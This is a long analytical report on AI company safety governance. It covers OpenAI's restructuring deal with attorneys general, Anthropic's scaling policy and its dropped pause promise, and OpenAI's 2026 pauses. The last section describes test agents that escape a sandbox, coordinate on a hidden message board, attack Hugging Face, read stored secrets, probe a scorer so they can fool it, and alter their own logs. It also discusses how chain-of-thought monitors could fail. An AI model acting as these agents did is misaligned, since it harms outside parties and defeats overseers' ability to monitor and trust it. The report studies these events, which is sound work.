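Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 was an attempt to do so, but it lasted only four days. The new structure gives stronger grounds for his doubt. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but at the time of the deal all of its own directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be removing themselves. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

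According to the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee already had the power to halt a release and would keep it, so this power did not come from the attorneys general either. The deal left the nonprofit with less control than the old structure, in which it controlled everything, but with much more than the December plan, which would have given it no more say than any other minority shareholder. Critics and supporters of the deal disagree partly because they compare it with different alternatives.

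It is harder to say whether the nonprofit gained or lost money. If OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company whose profits never exceed the caps, the nonprofit's 26% stake will probably be worth more than its old 2% stake and its claim on profits above the caps. If AGI brings in profits far above the caps, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit all of the excess, while the new one gives most of it to other shareholders. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate how high profits would have to be for the nonprofit to end up worse off.

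The nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The October stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion. The nonprofit's committee must decide whether to hold back a model, and Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of more shares could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed.

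On balance, the concession on safety was real, but the directors might never use the powers it gave the nonprofit. The coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still said that the restructuring as a whole went against OpenAI's mission.

### Why OpenAI conceded this much

The attorneys general had leverage because they could block a transaction that OpenAI needed. This fits the simple model of when companies concede. Holding out risked $20 billion from SoftBank alone, and probably OpenAI's chance of selling shares to the public. OpenAI gave up fairly little by conceding, because investors wanted ordinary shares without a profit cap, and it could provide those while leaving safety decisions with the nonprofit. It did not concede the demands that would have cost investors most, which were to keep the profit caps and to let the nonprofit govern AGI.

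The critics could not have put any of this money at risk themselves. They gave the attorneys general a legal argument, estimates of what the nonprofit's control was worth, and accounts from people who had worked at OpenAI. Some of the final conditions match what they had asked for. In their letters, they had stressed the OpenAI Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The deal requires the new company to publish the Charter as its principles, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the "key concessions". But both attorneys general had their own lawyers and advisers, who might have asked for the same conditions without the letters.

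Advocates who work through officials also have to accept the officials' priorities. Bonta obtained a commitment that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in California, which does nothing for safety. The method is hard to repeat at other AI companies. Google and Anthropic did not start as charities, so no attorney general can block their restructurings to protect charitable assets.

### The conditions in 2026

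OpenAI had a year to appoint a second nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The review also wrongly says that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to give the Safety and Security Committee enough staff and money. Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to do this, but the memorandum contains no such clause.

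OpenAI does not appear to have announced any case in which the committee stopped a release. Blocking a release would not have prevented the year's most serious failure, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because those agents ran on experimental models that the company was still testing. The committee also oversees model development, so it could have demanded better safeguards for testing, but only if it had known that the existing ones were inadequate.

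At the end of September, after the attack, Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Jennings's office had done the same. In November Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company. He alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If this is true, the regular meetings OpenAI had agreed to did not make it open with his office after the attack.

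Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so he probably could have sued without the 2025 agreement. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had no such agreement and issued a subpoena in August, before California did.

Advocates have meanwhile tried to use OpenAI's next big transaction, its initial public offering, for which it filed in June 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California groups, asked Bonta to have independent experts value the nonprofit's assets before the offering and to check whether its board was independent enough, according to the Economic Security Project. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract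 with Cerebras, a chip company. *OpenAI Report Card* puts that contract at $20 billion and says that Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras.

Bonta has less leverage over the share sale than he had over the restructuring. The memorandum does not require 21 days' notice of a sale of shares to the public unless the sale also changes who controls the company or weakens the nonprofit's rights. He could still go to court if he thought OpenAI had broken the agreement, but he would have to prove it, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had to satisfy him before it could safely restructure.

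## Written safety frameworks and Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The idea came from a small group of outside evaluators. By the end of 2025 eleven other companies had published similar rules, and California had passed a law requiring them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise, which it could do without anyone else's consent. OpenAI, by contrast, needs California's consent to end the agreement it signed in 2025.

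### From an evaluators' proposal to company rules

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In early 2023 the team tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could get money, copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help. No company had said beforehand what it would do if a model passed such a test.

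ARC Evals proposed that each developer publish a "responsible scaling policy". The developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would stop building more capable models until those protections improved.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. ARC Evals published its own explanation a week later. Companies seldom credit outsiders so openly, so the evaluators almost certainly influenced the design. But Anthropic was easy to persuade, because its founders had left OpenAI partly to put more weight on safety, and that autumn the British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit. Anthropic would probably have written some kind of safety policy anyway, but perhaps not one with a promise to pause.

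Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy in a "race to the top", and that governments would later turn such policies into law. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework in which it promised less about how it would respond to a dangerous model.

Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that February. Anthropic's example had not led them to publish in the previous 16 months, so the deadline probably mattered more to them.

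### How a framework turns a worry into a decision

An executive can agree that AI might help someone make a biological weapon and still have no idea what to do about it on Monday. A framework divides the worry into smaller questions that staff can answer. At Anthropic, the steps for this danger were roughly as follows:

1. The policy sets a capability threshold. Anthropic chose a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
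2. Staff test whether the model has reached the threshold. They use quick tests of its knowledge and slower trials, including laboratory work.
3. If it has, the company must add a specified set of safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones, and measures against theft of the model.
4. Named people decide whether the model has reached the threshold. From October 2024 these were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

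The policy also required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if staff could not show that it was safely below. Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite rule before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's staff had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold. They could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though they had not established that it had crossed. The company therefore released the model in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

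The safeguards used computing power that could have served customers. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2025, classifiers of this kind cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. Anthropic went ahead with the release, but its use of computing power for safeguards puts the decision at the fourth step on the scale of outcomes, a commitment of resources.

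Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because the test results were ambiguous. Without a rule, executives who wanted to release the model could have cited that ambiguity as a reason to do nothing. Fear of a scandal might also have persuaded them to act, and some rivals have since added similar classifiers.

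Anthropic's safeguards did not work as well as the company thought. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its earlier estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The rule was in force and the company thought it was following it, so this was decoupling without any sign of bad faith.

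### Low marks for the whole industry

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published scores for the twelve companies' frameworks, based on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Most companies described pausing with phrases such as "may consider", and these leave executives free to do as they like. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against competitors' models, and Stelling and colleagues warned that this could lower standards across the industry, with each company pointing to the others. Some companies had weakened commitments between versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

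The low marks partly reflect the comparison with industries such as aviation, which have had decades to develop their rules. Anthropic's framework scored highest, and the company rewrote it about two months later.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the main differences:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
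|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards fell short | No such promise |
| Less careful rivals | Start with strict safeguards, with freedom to relax them | Start with weaker ones and strengthen them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protection against theft by foreign states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
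| Reporting | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model reaches that threshold | Risk reports every three to six months, and public safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's if those worked better and cost about the same.

Anthropic's promise to pause had always been weaker than its reputation suggested. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the safety levels only "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily. The first version also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where a competitor was merely about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since competitors were likely to do that eventually, Anthropic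 could probably have avoided a pause without changing the policy again.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing posed a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

A little algebra shows where people disagree. Suppose a pause removes a risk *a* from Anthropic's own models but adds a risk *b* by giving less careful companies the lead. The pause makes the world safer only if *a* is greater than *b*. Williams and Freund add another consideration, that a pause would be a credible warning and might get governments or rivals to act. If that reduces the risk by *s*, the condition becomes

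*a* + *s* > *b*

Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if *b* is large and *s* is small, and nobody has measured either. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's second reason was that the tests were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

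The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Some later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". In a press statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

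### Who defended it, and what critics replied

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, which removed the policy's strictest part, and defended the new version in a long blog post. He had promoted responsible scaling policies early on, in 2023, when he worked outside the company for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, defended the change in comments to TIME, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, though, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to change his mind.

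There is little public evidence that Anthropic's staff opposed the change. They may have agreed with it, or argued against it in private meetings.

Outside critics objected most strongly to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments in important decisions. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety also cited the change. The exception was public, as Anthropic's defenders can point out, but it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that the company failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding.

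Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also point out that if Anthropic thinks the problem needs collective action, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

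### What the laws hold in place

Governments had already started turning the frameworks into law. California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

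These laws are probably the most important result of the evaluators' proposal. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. Like the Harvard anaesthetists' committee, legislators could start from rules that many of the people affected already accepted.

However, the laws let companies write most of the rules themselves. SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise, and did not prevent this because it lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons. SB 53's fine is also small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is a much stronger deterrent.

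Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that this framework was weaker than the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and contained nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the framework and version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as necessary for flexibility.

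### METR returns as a reviewer

The risk reports gave METR a new role checking the company's reasoning. METR had already reviewed a trial version in October 2025. That version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their makers' wishes at "very low, but not fully negligible".

In its first full report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests and the months since the model's release had given it better reasons to think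 the risk was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the review seems to have improved the text, but it did not change how Anthropic handled any model.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), covered stronger models and assessed the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit many kinds of harm. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

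In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

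If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This time the public could check much less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and saying that this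 evidence could help other developers move faster.

A committee of the British parliament asked about the missing material. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to provide the material and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. White also repeated METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

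Version 3.0 had set its threshold at compressing two years of progress into one, which is also a doubling. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the policy used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If AI caused just over half of the increase, it would on its own have made progress about one and a half times as fast, not far short of the threshold. Anthropic had already revised the threshold by August, as any company that sets its own thresholds can do when its models get close to them.

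*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its published reviews are fairly good evidence that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can call a report inadequate but cannot stop Anthropic from training the next model.

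### Why the safeguards outlasted the promise

Anthropic says that it could introduce the May 2025 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. With a long pause, it could have lost its place among the leading developers, and the investors and researchers that place had attracted. In the simple model of when companies concede, the promise to pause was easy to make in 2023 because a pause seemed far away, and it became harder to keep with every improvement in the models. Anthropic removed the promise before anyone found out whether the company would have kept it.

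METR had persuaded Anthropic with a well-designed framework, and people inside the company had found it useful for getting safeguards built. But neither METR nor those insiders could penalize the company for changing its mind. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop models whose risks it could not control. Version 3.0 of the framework is hard to reconcile with that promise, but the signatories had given nobody the power to enforce it.

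Anthropic still made costly decisions after dropping the promise. In October 2026 Amodei listed several from the previous year, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. An executive can make such decisions case by case without a framework, but staff and outsiders then have no rule to cite when the executive decides the other way.

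Amodei has since asked for restraint that would apply to everyone. In September 2026 he called on companies to "pace the frontier", and in December he proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law fits the collective action argument for version 3.0, since it would bind Anthropic's American rivals too. But according to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

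## OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, July to December 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it, but OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 and a larger part in September. Each pause came after AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment. In July, the escaped agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable product, between the two pauses, and it fired three safety researchers around the end of the second.

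### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models in the tests had weaker safeguards than the ones customers use, and most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never planned to release. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task on its own, had to solve a problem from a set called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and some of those may be impossible.

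Many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

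Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but expected the scorer to reject answers from an agent that had cheated. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

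### Warnings before the attack

Staff and security tools had detected parts of this since May. The dates below come from OpenAI, Axios and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The tests continued |
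| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made a shared software service fail | The security team fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
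| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it realised that its agents were responsible |

On-call staff traced an alert to the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July failure did not know the board existed. Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where different groups each knew some of the facts about the O-rings. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that saw the agents in May asked anyone to stop the tests, so managers may have ignored a warning or never received one.

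At the time, OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, which it considered its riskiest work, but not on these tests of hacking ability. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it has improved them since then, partly by using what it learned from the attack.

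### The first pause

OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in the attack on 21 July and announced strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". Immediately after the incident, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or use online tools. Staff then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

In early August, the company also became worried about Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that tests could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

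On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had not paused development over safety before, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

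OpenAI said the changes had come at "great cost" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Their estimate excludes staff time and delayed research. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run each monitored model.

OpenAI promised its superalignment team the same percentage in 2023, but of a much larger total. The monitoring rule is easier to enforce than that promise because staff may not run certain tests and training without the monitors.

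Much of OpenAI's research continued during the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Researchers may have run many small experiments because the large ones had stopped, so the figure doesn't show that the pause had little effect on OpenAI's work.

OpenAI released Astra to customers in early September, little more than two weeks after announcing the pause. Axios had reported in August that the company was delaying the release, but it is unclear for how long. A few days after the release, OpenAI revealed that it had an even more powerful model, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The pause delayed training that OpenAI wanted to do, but the company still released Astra and had a stronger model in development.

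### Six days at OpenAI

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, met OpenAI's executives and asked for full details of the attack and $100 million of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. METR publicly called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. By the end of July, OpenAI had agreed to an outside assessment, The Decoder reported.

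Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly because the researchers had said their data was incomplete. They received about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes.

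OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July and on how the agents behaved. METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR had called for investigations of root causes, but this one left out most of what staff and managers had done. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

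OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Like METR's reviews of Anthropic, this investigation depended on the company's goodwill. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have trade secrets. METR could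 not investigate OpenAI's decisions, whereas the commission that investigated Challenger could question the managers who had decided to launch.

OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. But METR found that they were mostly looking for information about the scorer, and that some had learned to falsify parts of their own records. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained such changes, all of them small. A company that relies on an agent's records to catch misbehaviour needs to know whether the agent can alter them.

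### What Pachocki argued

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on 6 September, three days after the release of Astra. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety requirements were in place.

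Pachocki also argued that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring its models' chains of thought, a method on which it had just spent so much. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, so that the model has no incentive to hide its plans. But Pachocki said that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which training has to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. If he is right, the August safeguards will weaken as the models improve, even if OpenAI keeps paying for them.

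He thought the best argument for building smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other dangerous AI systems, but said this must not become an excuse for recklessness. OpenAI was still working on AI that could do AI research, because he believed a company had to do so to stay at the frontier. He stressed that speeding up such research was not necessarily the right choice for the field.

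Pachocki wanted governments to turn safety frameworks into requirements for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Three days later, *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026) announced that OpenAI would push Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was sceptical. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected any pause because he believed China would not stop.

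Unlike the middle managers in the studies of issue selling, Pachocki was already near the top of his organisation. He had also presented the August pause to reporters. His essay is good evidence that at least one powerful person at OpenAI thought slowing down was sometimes necessary, but he published it too late for it to have caused the first pause.

### The second pause

Between August and late September, OpenAI disclosed dozens more cases in which its agents had acted online without permission. In some, the agents had affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others they had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all of these cases had happened by 20 July, so the company could still say that its new safeguards were working.

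On 20 September another OpenAI agent gained access to the internet. It was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web when it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

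The agent had done far less harm than the ones in July, yet OpenAI stopped more work, pausing all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because that assumption had turned out to be false, OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument.

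OpenAI's new rules mostly put the burden of proof on people who want to continue, whereas NASA's managers before the Challenger launch put it on those who wanted to delay. When the monitors raise an alert of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. To end the September pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have people try to break the system again. But OpenAI itself judged whether this proof was good enough, and it ended the pause on 1 October.

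In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out more permanent changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers around it. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also expanded its use of safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A review could give a worried employee a set time to object, months before launch. It could also become a formality, since events in September had already shown that a safety case can rest on a false assumption. METR's October review of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents found gaps, and the company has since widened that monitoring.

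### The three dismissals

On 1 October, the day the second pause ended, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

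*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the accounts they gave a week later. Korbak said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of looking at an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never did.

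What OpenAI told Balesni is less clear. His work on monitoring commitments involved people at other companies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The complaint against him may therefore have been about what he shared. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

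OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and it did not connect the firings to METR or to the attack. On 1 September, The Information had reported worries that Astra was hard to monitor. The three who were fired also denied telling the publication about those worries.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks each of them mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The company may have found real violations by three people in the same week, enforced its rules more strictly against people whose work was inconvenient, or both.

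The effect on other staff depends only partly on the answer. The next employee to act as a contact for an outside investigator will know that Korbak lost his job and says it was because of how he did the same work. That employee may check with a lawyer before answering a question, or answer less fully. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors could see. OpenAI went ahead with its programme of embedded assessors in November, but gave the assessors less access than Altman had promised.

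### What caused the pauses

OpenAI gave different accounts of what caused the first pause. Its August announcement cited both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it listed delayed training runs among its responses to the attack. Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July, before the tests that led OpenAI to its conclusion about Astra. Reuters asked OpenAI when the slowdown had begun, but the company did not answer (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If Kahn is right, the attack started the pause, and Astra gave OpenAI a reason to keep some restrictions.

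OpenAI also had good business reasons to pause some kinds of training for two weeks, whatever its leaders thought about the danger to everyone else. The agents had broken into its own systems during the attack. Another such break-in would probably have hurt the company more than the pause did, especially while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic did not pause, although it had disclosed attacks by its own models that summer and faced many of the same worried legislators. If political pressure had been the main cause of OpenAI's pause, Anthropic might have paused too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI's incident was also the only one reported by mid-August in which a model had escaped from a closed test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses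 some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). At the other companies, someone had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

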